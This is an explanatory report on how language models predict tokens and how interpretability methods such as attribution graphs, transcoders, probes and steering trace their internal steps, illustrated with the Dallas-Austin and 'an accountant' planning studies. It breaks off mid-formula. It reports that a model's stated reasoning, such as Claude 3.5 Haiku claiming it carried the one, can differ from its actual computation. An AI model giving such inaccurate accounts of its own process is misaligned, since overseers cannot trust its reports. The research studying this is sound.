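# How language models complete sentences internally, and how that differs from what they say they did

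## How a language model produces a sentence

A large language model is a neural network that estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on these models. A program gives the network the user's question, picks a next word using the network's estimates, adds that word to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Engineers write the program and design the network, but the network's procedure for making its estimates comes from training on very large amounts of text. For most of what these models do, nobody knows what that procedure is. Researchers have been tracing parts of it for some years, and in 2025 a new method let them examine a commercial model more closely. Some of these parts differ from what a person would have guessed, and some differ from the explanation the model writes when a user asks how it got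 its answer.

### One token at a time

Language models read and write tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark such as a comma. In English most tokens are whole words, while words in other languages are more often split into smaller pieces. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a 12-word German example.

Their running example in English is the phrase "So long and thanks for". Given these five words, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In a version simplified to four candidates, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program then either takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Commercial chatbots mostly use some form of random drawing, because greedy text tends to be dull and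 repetitive. But greedy decoding is useful to experimenters because the same model given the same text will always write the same continuation.

Suppose the program picks "all". It adds the word to the text, and the network runs again, now over six words. This time "the" has the highest probability, 0.77. Each run of the network over the text so far is called a forward pass, and it produces probabilities for a single next token. A reply of two hundred tokens therefore takes two hundred passes, and each token picked becomes part of the input to every later pass.

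Answering a question works the same way. If the text reads "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:", a well-trained network gives "Charles" a high probability, and once "Charles" is added to the text, it gives "Darwin" a high probability. The loop has no separate step for looking up facts or doing arithmetic, so whatever the network does to find "Charles" happens inside a forward pass.

### Inside a forward pass

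The network first turns each token into a long list of numbers. Tokens with related meanings get similar lists, so the list for "sweet" is closer to those for "honey" and "candy" than to the one for "soup". The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, each layer has two parts, which researchers also call layers.

The first part is the attention layer, which moves information between token positions. At the position of "it" in a sentence, attention may bring in information from the position of the noun to which "it" refers. The second part is the MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron", an old name for a simple neural network), which processes the information at one position without consulting any other. Each part adds its result to the numbers already there. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large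 Language Models* (2026) gives the rule for a single position as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list of numbers at that position after layer $\ell$, and the two $\Delta$ terms are what attention and the MLP add to it. The numbers a network computes at a given layer and position while it runs are called its activations.

The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers at each position. Each layer updates these numbers twice, so every position goes through 64 successive updates before the network produces a probability. This allows several intermediate steps before a single word, none of which need to appear in the text.

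After the last layer, the network turns the list at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. In the example from Jurafsky and Martin, the four scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to 7.49, and dividing 3.32 by 7.49 gives the probability of 0.44 for "all".

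In these models, attention lets each position take in information from itself and earlier positions, but not from later ones. Only the final position has access to the whole text, so the model produces the next token from there.

The one-way rule also means that adding a token to the end of a text leaves the activations at all earlier positions unchanged. Attention at the new position can draw on those activations, so each step has access to more than the written words. If the network computes something at a line break, that result remains available while it writes the entire next line, even though no token in the text shows it. Writing one token at a time therefore does not by itself rule out preparation for a later word.

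### What training rewards

The behaviour of a network depends on its parameters, the numbers by which it multiplies and shifts its inputs. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion of them. Nobody sets them by hand. In the first and most basic stage of training, pretraining, a training program shows the network running text, much of it from the web, and at every position compares the network's probabilities with the token that in fact comes next. The measure of error, or loss, over a passage is

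$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

The program takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to each true next token, and averages these values over the $T$ positions in the passage. If the text continues with "all", to which the network gave a probability of 0.44, that position contributes about 0.82 (using natural logarithms). If it continues with "that", at 0.08, the position contributes about 2.53. The program then changes all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and moves on to more text. During this stage the network always sees the true preceding words, even where it would have written something else.

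This formula uses only one quantity from the network at each position, the probability of the correct token, and doesn't measure how the network arrived at it. The mathematician Claude Shannon studied the same task with human players around 1950, asking them to guess a hidden text letter by letter and correcting each mistake. In the example that Jurafsky and Martin reprint, the player gets "THE" right, has to be told the first three letters of "ROOM", and then supplies the "M". The score sheet records only hits and misses, so it would look the same for a player who knew English spelling and for one who half remembered the passage.

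Many abilities can lower this loss. Completing "The square root of 4 is" takes arithmetic, and completing "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" takes literary knowledge. If a list of roses, dahlias and peonies is followed by "I was surrounded by", completing the sentence takes knowing that all three are flowers. Training adjusts the parameters towards whatever procedures help, and the engineers learn of these procedures only through the results.

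Jurafsky and Martin list three stages of training that follow pretraining in current models. Instruction tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but on a collection of instructions and good responses. Preference alignment has a different objective, which is to make a response that people (or another model) chose more likely than one they rejected. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, gives the model problems that take several steps and have a clear right answer, such as those in mathematics or logic, and rewards correct results. A finished chatbot still writes one token at a time, but its parameters no longer reflect the pretraining objective alone. How much this matters for the common claim that such models "only predict the next word" is discussed later in the report.

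### A carrot and a rabbit

A two-line poem shows how much the loop leaves unexplained. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, to complete a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model, taking the most probable token at each step, continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

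In the forward pass after "starving", the network gives a high probability to "rabbit", which rhymes with "grab it" and goes with both carrots and hunger. It could arrive at this word by improvising or by planning ahead. If it improvises, it writes "His hunger was like a starving" with no particular ending in view until the last position, where some parts of the computation favour words that rhyme and others favour words that make sense. The risk is that no rhyming word will fit by then. If it plans ahead, it already represents "rabbit" before it writes "His", and that representation later causes it to write the word.

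Both procedures fit the loop described above, and either could produce the same seven words with much the same probabilities. Neither the loss nor the poem shows which one the model used. The researchers expected the model to improvise, but their evidence pointed to planning.

The same gap exists for sums. A network that continues "36+59=" with "95" might have memorised the answer, might carry the one as schoolchildren do, or might use another method that its designers never considered. In this report, a workaround is a way of reaching the right word that differs from what a person would expect or from what the model describes. The term does not imply a fault in the model, and what counts as a workaround depends partly on what people expect. MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* uses the word similarly, for models that track moving objects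 by mathematical shortcuts between the steps of a sequence.

### Why asking the model does not settle it

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum in one word, and it wrote "95". When they asked it to explain briefly how it got that answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

The forward pass that produced "95" was over before the second question arrived. The model then generated its explanation over dozens of further passes, each of which gave probabilities for one more token. A model's account of its own steps is therefore more generated text, produced after the answer by the same process.

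A model's explanation of how it reached an answer could conceivably be accurate, because the later passes that produce the explanation can use attention to draw on activations from the earlier passes that produced the answer. But pretraining compared the model's tokens with tokens that people had written, and never compared an explanation with the computation behind an answer. People usually explain a sum by saying they carried the one, so the model is likely to write that whether or not the network carried anything. In this instance, the trace showed a different method.

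Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These tokens are already in the text when the network computes the answer, so they can affect it, unlike an explanation given afterwards. But reading the chain of thought is not enough to tell whether it affected a particular answer.

### The papers of March 2025

The people who build language models understand how they work little better than anyone else does. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, who studies the models at Harvard, compares their developers to a gardener who sows, waters and weeds a tomato plant but has no idea how the plant works. Developers can read every parameter and activation, but reading several billion numbers is not enough to understand how the model produces a sentence.

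On 27 March 2025 Anthropic published two papers meant to narrow this gap. *Circuit Tracing* describes a method that replaces part of the network with a more readable stand-in, built from units called features that often respond to one recognisable thing. The method then draws an attribution graph, a diagram of how features raised or lowered one another's activity as the model produced a particular token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, released the previous October. Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their selected examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts, and do not claim to show how common those mechanisms are.

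Anthropic's 2025 announcement, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, raises three questions that the loop does not answer. The first is whether Claude, which can write in dozens of languages, contains something like separate French and Chinese models, or does the main work in a form common to all languages and converts the result at the end. The second, the question of the couplet, is whether a model that writes one word at a time ever prepares for words further ahead. The third, about honesty, is whether the reasoning steps Claude writes out are the ones that led to its answer, or a plausible argument for a conclusion it had already reached.

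## How researchers trace a model's internal computation

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model could take the same two steps within one forward pass, or it could have memorised the ending of a similar sentence in its training text. Lindsey and colleagues studied this prompt in their first case study and found evidence of both.

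Researchers drew an attribution graph for a single prompt, then checked it by changing activations in the original model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the full procedure.

### Neurons and features

Each MLP layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers at a given position in the text by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. The layer's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' outputs. The obvious way to trace the model's computation on the Dallas prompt would be to look for a neuron that is active whenever the text is about Texas.

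Interpreting neurons one at a time mostly fails because a typical neuron is active for several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons that also help represent other concepts. Neuron activations are also rarely exactly zero, so it is hard to say when a neuron is "on".

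Some researchers dispute that neurons are a poor starting point. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of a sparse autoencoder, an older tool for making activations readable, and builds a circuit-tracing method on that finding. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than their features on every measure they tried, but those features came from a different kind of network than a sparse autoencoder, so the two results do not directly conflict.

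A sparse autoencoder takes in the activations at one point in a model and reconstructs them from a small number of active features. These features show what the model represents at that point, but not how it got from one representation to the next. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) used a variant called a transcoder, which takes in the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output. Researchers can therefore substitute a transcoder for the layer and trace how one feature affects another through it.

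### The cross-layer transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features are arranged in layers matching those of the original model. Each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP output at that layer and all later ones.

The first part, the encoder, computes how active each feature is:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

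Here $x^{\ell}$ is the list of numbers at one token position as it reaches the MLP at layer $\ell$. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ has one row of weights for each feature, and multiplying it by $x^{\ell}$ measures how well the list matches each row. JumpReLU sets every result below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Its output, $a^{\ell}$, is the list of feature activations.

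The second part, the decoder, turns active features into a prediction of what the MLP would have added:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The prediction $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ for layer $\ell$ is the sum of contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier layers. Each feature has a separate set of output weights for each layer it contributes to.

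Training changes the weights to make the following total as small as possible:

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \left\lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c \cdot \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The first sum is the squared difference between the predicted outputs and the true outputs $y^{\ell}$. The second is a penalty on active features. The function tanh is zero at zero and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds about $\lambda$ to the penalty however strong it is, and the total penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features. The penalty multiplies each activation by the size of the feature's output weights $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and enlarging the weights to compensate. The researchers choose the constants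 $\lambda$ and $c$.

The largest of these transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and the researchers trained it on about 16 billion tokens. On average, 235 features are active at each token, fewer than one in 100,000. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, so it misses part of what the MLP layers do.

The formula doesn't require a feature to correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as Texas. Researchers hope that a network forced to represent each token with few features will learn meaningful ones. Often it does, though some features remain polysemantic. For example, Ameisen and colleagues counted one feature among those for the basketball player Michael Jordan, although it is more active on the word "synergy".

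### From a replacement model to a single prompt

The researchers build what they call a replacement model by substituting the transcoder for all the MLP layers and leaving the attention layers unchanged. They tested this on a small 18-layer research model, using passages where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The best replacement model's most probable token matched the original's in 50% of cases. An error in one layer changes the input to the next, so small mistakes can build up.

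That is too imprecise to explain a single answer. So for each prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model, which adds two things from the original model's run on that prompt.

Researchers correct for the transcoder's errors at every layer and token position by taking the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction and adding it back as a fixed quantity. These corrections appear in the diagram as error nodes. An error node affects later features, but it has no inputs and nobody can interpret it. Its size measures how much of the computation the transcoder missed at that point.

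The researchers also freeze the attention patterns, the weights that set how much each position takes in from each earlier one. These weights normally depend on the text in a complicated way, but the researchers record them and hold them constant. They do the same for normalisation, a step that rescales the list of numbers before each layer. The path from one feature's output to another feature's input then involves only multiplication by fixed numbers and addition. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the diagram can show information about Dallas reaching the end of the sentence, but not why attention moved it there.

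The local replacement model exactly reproduces the original model's output on the prompt it was built for. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the explanation is right. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve at one point but can differ from it further away.

### Drawing the graph

An attribution graph has a node for each token of the prompt, each active feature at each position, each error node, and the most probable next tokens. An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ measures how much $s$ directly raised or lowered $t$ on this prompt:

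$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell \to t}\; W_{\text{enc},t}$$

The calculation starts with the source's activation $a_s$ and its output weights $W_{\text{dec},s}$ at each layer between the two features. The matrix $J_{\ell \to t}$ carries that output through the frozen attention and the running list of numbers to the target's position and layer. The target's input weights $W_{\text{enc},t}$ then measure how much of that output counts towards the target. If the source is inactive, $a_s$ is zero, so the edge is too.

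Since everything in between is linear, the edges into a feature add up to its total input $u_t$ before the threshold:

$$u_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

This makes the edges easy to interpret. If a Texas feature has a total input of 10, all of it positive, and the edge from a Dallas feature is 6, then the Dallas feature supplies 60% of the input. A single backward calculation from the target feature gives all its incoming edges.

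Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The program takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Calling the resulting matrix $\bar{A}$, it computes

$$B = \bar{A} + \bar{A}^2 + \bar{A}^3 + \dots = (I - \bar{A})^{-1} - I$$

The entry of $B$ for two nodes is the sum of the strengths of all paths between them, where a path's strength is the product of its edge weights. If Dallas supplies 0.6 of the input to Texas and Texas supplies 0.5 of the input to "Austin", that path counts for 0.3. The program ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps those that together account for about 80% of it, then prunes the edges in a similar way. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. Ameisen and colleagues say they set the threshold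 by hand. On one of their prompts, moving from a loose threshold to the default reduced the graph from 236 nodes to 55, but it also lowered a score for how much of the important nodes' input comes from features rather than errors, from 0.87 to 0.70.

In the last step, researchers label and group the features by hand. They label a feature by reading passages in which it is active and looking at the tokens whose scores it raises. Features in early layers tend to respond to particular words, and those in late layers tend to promote particular words, so both are fairly easy to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and take more work. The researchers then group features that play the same role for this prompt into a supernode. For example, several features may respond to Texas in different contexts, but the differences do not matter for finding its capital. Ameisen and colleagues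 tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough, and they accept that it is partly subjective.

For the Dallas prompt, the result is a diagram with a few boxes. Features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capital cities. The Texas group and the "say a capital" group both raise the score of "Austin", partly directly and partly through a group labelled "say Austin". Another edge runs from Dallas to "say Austin" without passing through Texas. This shortcut fits with the model having learned some direct association between the two cities.

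### Testing the graph on the original model

All of this describes the replacement model. The transcoder's training compared only its predicted MLP outputs with the real ones, so it could match them by a different mechanism from the original model's. A graph is therefore a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku. To test it, the researchers change chosen activations while the original model runs and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

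Lindsey and colleagues labeled and grouped the features before measuring any effects. They then inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting the Dallas features reduced the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. The model then named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features reduced "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital. These results fit a diagram with two separate routes that meet near the output.

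Swapping features gives more convincing evidence. The researchers traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph, with California features where the Texas features had been. They then inhibited the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still said Dallas and did not mention California, so the model must have computed the capital from its internal representation of the state. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not give that answer. Swaps with places that are not US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention, which may mean that those features fit the mechanism less well. None of these tests measures how much the memorised link contributes when nobody interferes.

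Setting features to zero in an intervention often has too little effect on the output, so the researchers use negative multiples instead. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism and that the rest continues unchanged. They also have to choose a range of layers for the change, and they hold the MLP outputs in that range at values computed in advance. This prevents the same change from being counted twice, but it also nearly guarantees that some direct effects will match the graph. If A raises B and B raises C in the graph, a drop in B after inhibiting A is weak evidence for the graph, and the more important test is whether C and the final token also change as expected. *Circuit Tracing* also keeps the attention patterns fixed during these tests, so the tests do not measure how attention would have reacted.

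Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues ran a broader check. They switched off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph had predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is high enough to take the graphs seriously as hypotheses but too low to skip the intervention in any single case.

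### Tracing models outside Anthropic

Claude's parameters are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on it. They can use open models, whose parameters anyone can download, but they need a transcoder for the model they choose, and cross-layer transcoders take a lot of computing time to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's open Gemma 2 models takes about 210 hours on one H100, a processor built for AI work. For the 9-billion-parameter version, they estimate that a transcoder with 5 million features takes 3,844 hours.

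A per-layer transcoder keeps only the term $\ell' = \ell$ in the decoder formula above, so each feature contributes only to its own layer. This makes it simpler to train, because researchers can train one layer at a time. Its graphs are longer, however, because when several layers in a row strengthen the same signal, each has its own feature for it. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1.

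The shorter, cross-layer graph is easier to read but not always more accurate. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then strengthen each other. The cross-layer graph omits this exchange, which is an error if the original model works that way. In a joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations compared the two designs on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model. They found cross-layer transcoders generally better than per-layer ones, but not dramatically so.

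*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the main open tool, a software library. The library takes a model, its transcoders and a prompt, then computes the attribution graph, prunes it, displays it for labelling and runs interventions. It comes with per-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), a small Llama model, and five models in Alibaba's Qwen-3 family with up to 14 billion parameters. It also has cross-layer transcoders for the Gemma and Llama models. People who do not write code can use it through the website Neuronpedia, where users had generated over 7,000 graphs by the time of the joint review. Neuronpedia has since added a version of circuit tracing that includes attention.

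Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on the Gemma model, using a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features. They again found Texas features between Dallas and Austin. At first, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 0.441 and no other token more than 0.08. Between layers 16 and 21, they then multiplied the Texas features by −4 and raised the California features to ten times their original value. "Sacramento" rose to 0.303, making it the most probable token, and "Austin" fell to 0.087. The joint review reports shortcut paths from Dallas to Austin in this model too. Some of the remaining 0.087 could come from such a path or from Texas features that the transcoder missed, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

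So the two-step route is not unique to Claude, although three of the paper's four authors list Anthropic as their affiliation and the library grew out of an Anthropic fellowship. Goodfire, an interpretability company, ran a more independent check by building its own cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2. It studied how the model continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11, a task whose mechanism other researchers had worked out in 2023. Many of the features made sense. One was active only for years ending near 11, and it promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. Goodfire regards the results as a replication, but notes that transcoders may break a computation into different pieces than other methods do.

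### Probes and steering

Most research on the inside of language models uses cheaper tools. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To test for Texas, they would collect activations $h$ from many sentences, some about places in Texas and some not, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p(\text{Texas}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

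comes out close to 1 for the Texas sentences and close to 0 for the rest. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations contain information about whether the place is in Texas.

But the model may not use the information a probe finds. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future tokens from its activations, even though the task involves no planning. Similarly, a probe might detect Texas on the Dallas prompt even if the model answered entirely by the shortcut.

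Steering does change the model's behaviour. The simplest way to find a direction to steer in is to subtract one average from another. Researchers run the model on a set of prompts $P$ that have some property and a set $Q$ that lack it, record the activations at one layer and position, and compute

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} h(q)$$

They then run the model on a new prompt and replace the activations $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. If $P$ contains prompts about California and $Q$ contains prompts about Texas, subtracting the averages cancels most of what the two sets share and leaves a direction that runs roughly from Texas to California.

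Anything else that differs between the sets ends up in $v$. If the Texas prompts mention oil more often, the direction will be partly about oil. If adding $v$ to the Dallas prompt produced "Sacramento", this would show that the direction can change the answer, but not how. It might act as a substitute for the state, as the California features did, or it might raise the score of "Sacramento" directly.

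Probes and steering directions also require the researcher to know what to look for. Someone who suspects a Texas step can build a probe or a steering direction for it, whereas an attribution graph can reveal a step nobody thought to test, such as the shortcut. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues treat the approaches as complementary, using graphs to suggest hypotheses and targeted experiments to check them. Probes and steering directions don't need a transcoder, though, so researchers can use them on any model whose activations they can read and change.

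## Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun is written

A chatbot asked what to call someone who studies the stars will probably answer "An astronomer". English uses "an" before a vowel sound and "a" before a consonant sound, so the right article depends on a noun the model has not yet written. The network needs some information about that noun to give "An" a higher probability than "A". This is about the smallest case of looking ahead in English. Pretraining rewards looking ahead here because predicting "a" before "astronomer" increases the loss.

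But a network can also do fairly well by ignoring the noun, since "a" is much more common than "an". *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* describes a test of the large version of GPT-2 on about 10 million tokens of text. The word "an" occurred about 12,000 times, but the model made it the most probable next token only about 1,500 times. The model did predict "an", with a probability of 64%, after a prompt that began with a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree and continued "I climbed up the apple tree and picked".

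The researchers then changed "apple" to "lemon", which made the model prefer "a". Copying one neuron's activation from the apple run into the lemon run restored half of the original difference between the scores of "an" and "a". This neuron's output weights closely match the numbers that represent "an", so it raises that word's score directly. The experiment identifies a late step in writing "an". It does not show whether the network represents a noun before writing it, and "apple" was already in this prompt.

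### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen define planning by two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that the model internally represents a word at least two tokens ahead, and this representation causes it to write that word. The second, backward planning, is that the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that lead up to that word. If a representation of "accountant" causes the model to write "an" and then "accountant", it meets both conditions.

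A model can plan a later word (forward planning) without using that plan to choose the words before it (backward planning). While processing "The capital of Texas", it may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the representation probably plays no part in producing the "is" in between, which would be the same for any capital.

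Both conditions concern causes, so decoding a future word from the activations is not enough to show that a model meets them. A probe could predict a later 10 in the model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but the model need not use any representation of the 10 to write it or the numbers before it. The model would then meet neither condition. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a paper about rhyme, also distinguishes information that a model encodes from information that it uses.

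Hanna and Ameisen also found this gap when they gave several models the first sentence of a simple story and asked for one more sentence that introduced an animal. A probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt could often predict which of the four most common animals the model would choose. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the probe's F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer but the first.

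The researchers then replaced the activations at that token, in all layers, with activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model had been using what the probe found, it should have switched to the other animal. Every model tested switched in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal did not change. The model could still attend to earlier tokens of its original prompt, so the test does not rule out a plan stored there. But the sentences themselves showed little sign of preparation. One introduced "a small, curious fox", a description that fits many other animals.

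### Three agreement tasks

A fairer test of planning requires prompts in which the next word depends on a later one. Hanna and Ameisen built three sets of such prompts and ran them on Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

| Task | Example prompt | Next word | Later word | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant | 458 |
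| is/are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 | 360 |
| el/la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo | 411 |

The Spanish prompt means "The marine animal with eight tentacles is", and the answer is "the octopus". Each article prompt began with one completed example, because without it the models tended not to continue with an article.

The researchers report recall separately for "a" and "an". Recall for "an" is the share of prompts requiring "an" where the model gave "an" the highest probability as the next token. Overall accuracy would be misleading because 353 of the 458 article prompts require "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time.

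The two smallest models always chose "a". Recall of "an" rose with size in the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, but exceeded 0.8 only in the 14-billion-parameter model. Recall of "a" exceeded 0.8 in all five models.

The verb task gave a similar pattern. All the models could write "are", but the two smallest failed to write "is", and the 4-billion-parameter model scored just below chance on "is". Models with 8 billion parameters or more made no mistakes.

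The small models had trouble with "is" because they did not use the number to choose the verb, although they could work it out by subtraction. When the researchers supplied the verb, these models nearly always continued with the right number, even after a wrong verb, producing phrases such as "there are 1 dog". The 14-billion model and a 32-billion one were more sensitive to grammar. After a wrong "is", they tended to write "1" even though the subtraction gave another number.

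### The "accountant" features

The attribution graph for the financial records prompt shows how the 14-billion-parameter model arrives at "an". Features for "accountant" are active at the word "is", before the model begins its answer. They activate features that promote "an" and others that promote the start of "accountant". The "accountant" features also respond to the word in ordinary text, so they seem to represent the word itself and have no special role in planning.

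Hanna and Ameisen used a rule to find such features automatically across the whole set of prompts. A feature counted as a planning feature if it was active at the last token of the prompt and met one of two criteria: it raised the score of the expected noun or its first part, or the noun appeared in five of the ten texts that activated the feature most.

Researchers set a model's planning features to zero on prompts where it had chosen the right article. The probability of the right article fell where "an" was right and hardly changed where "a" was right. They then multiplied the features by five on prompts where a model had chosen wrongly. This greatly raised the probability of "an" where "an" was right, and had almost no effect where "a" was right. As a control, they made the same changes to randomly chosen active features. Zeroing these occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them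 did not help.

The researchers attribute the difference to models needing planning features mainly when the right answer differs from their default. A model that loses its representation of "therapist" defaults to "a", the more common article, which is correct, but the same default is wrong if it loses "accountant". A correct "a" is therefore weak evidence of planning, because a model could write it without representing the noun.

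Multiplying the features also worked in the 4-billion and 8-billion models, which often fail without it. These models had many active planning features on the "an" prompts they got right and noticeably fewer on those they got wrong. The 14-billion model had many in both cases. The mid-sized models seem to have a similar mechanism but don't activate it reliably.

### Two simpler explanations

The "accountant" features might favour "an" only because their output weights resemble the numbers for "an", as those of the GPT-2 neuron do. In that case, another part of the network would make both articles more likely wherever an article was needed, and the resemblance would make "an" more likely than "a". This would still strictly meet the definition of backward planning, since the representation of the noun would cause the article, but the network would not work out the article from the noun in a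 separate step.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all other features at their original values, which left only the direct effect on the output. Zeroing the features did less harm than before, and multiplying them by five lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. So most of the original effect must have passed through later features, such as those that promote "a" or "an".

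Alternatively, the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit that happens to take several tokens, so that choosing "an" would be like starting a long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same mechanism appears in "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1" is much less likely to be a unit. Features for the number 1 were active before the verb, and changing them affected the probability of "is" much as changing the "accountant" features affected "an". But when the researchers held the other features fixed, the direct effect in the verb task, though small, was larger than in the article task. The verb task is therefore the better answer to the single-unit explanation but is less decisive against the resemblance explanation.

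Invented words can also test whether a model relies on stored phrases, because it cannot have stored an article with a word it has never seen. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, ran this test on small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models (1 to 3 billion parameters). They began with the embeddings of real words, which are the lists of numbers that represent tokens before a network's first layer.

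A linear probe learned to separate words that begin with a vowel sound from words that begin with a consonant sound. Its training words were ones like "apple" and "banana", where the first letter gives the right answer, and its test words were exceptions such as "hour" and "university". The probe correctly classified all 41 exceptions for the Llama model, 39 of 41 for Qwen and 49 of 50 for Gemma. It had therefore found a direction in the embeddings that tracks a word's first sound, even when the first letter suggests the wrong one.

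To see whether the models use this direction, Kim and Lee made up 500 embeddings that statistically resembled those of real words. For each one, $z$, they removed whatever part lay along the sound direction $d$ and added back a chosen amount $\alpha$:

$$z(\alpha) = z - (z \cdot d)\,d + \alpha d$$

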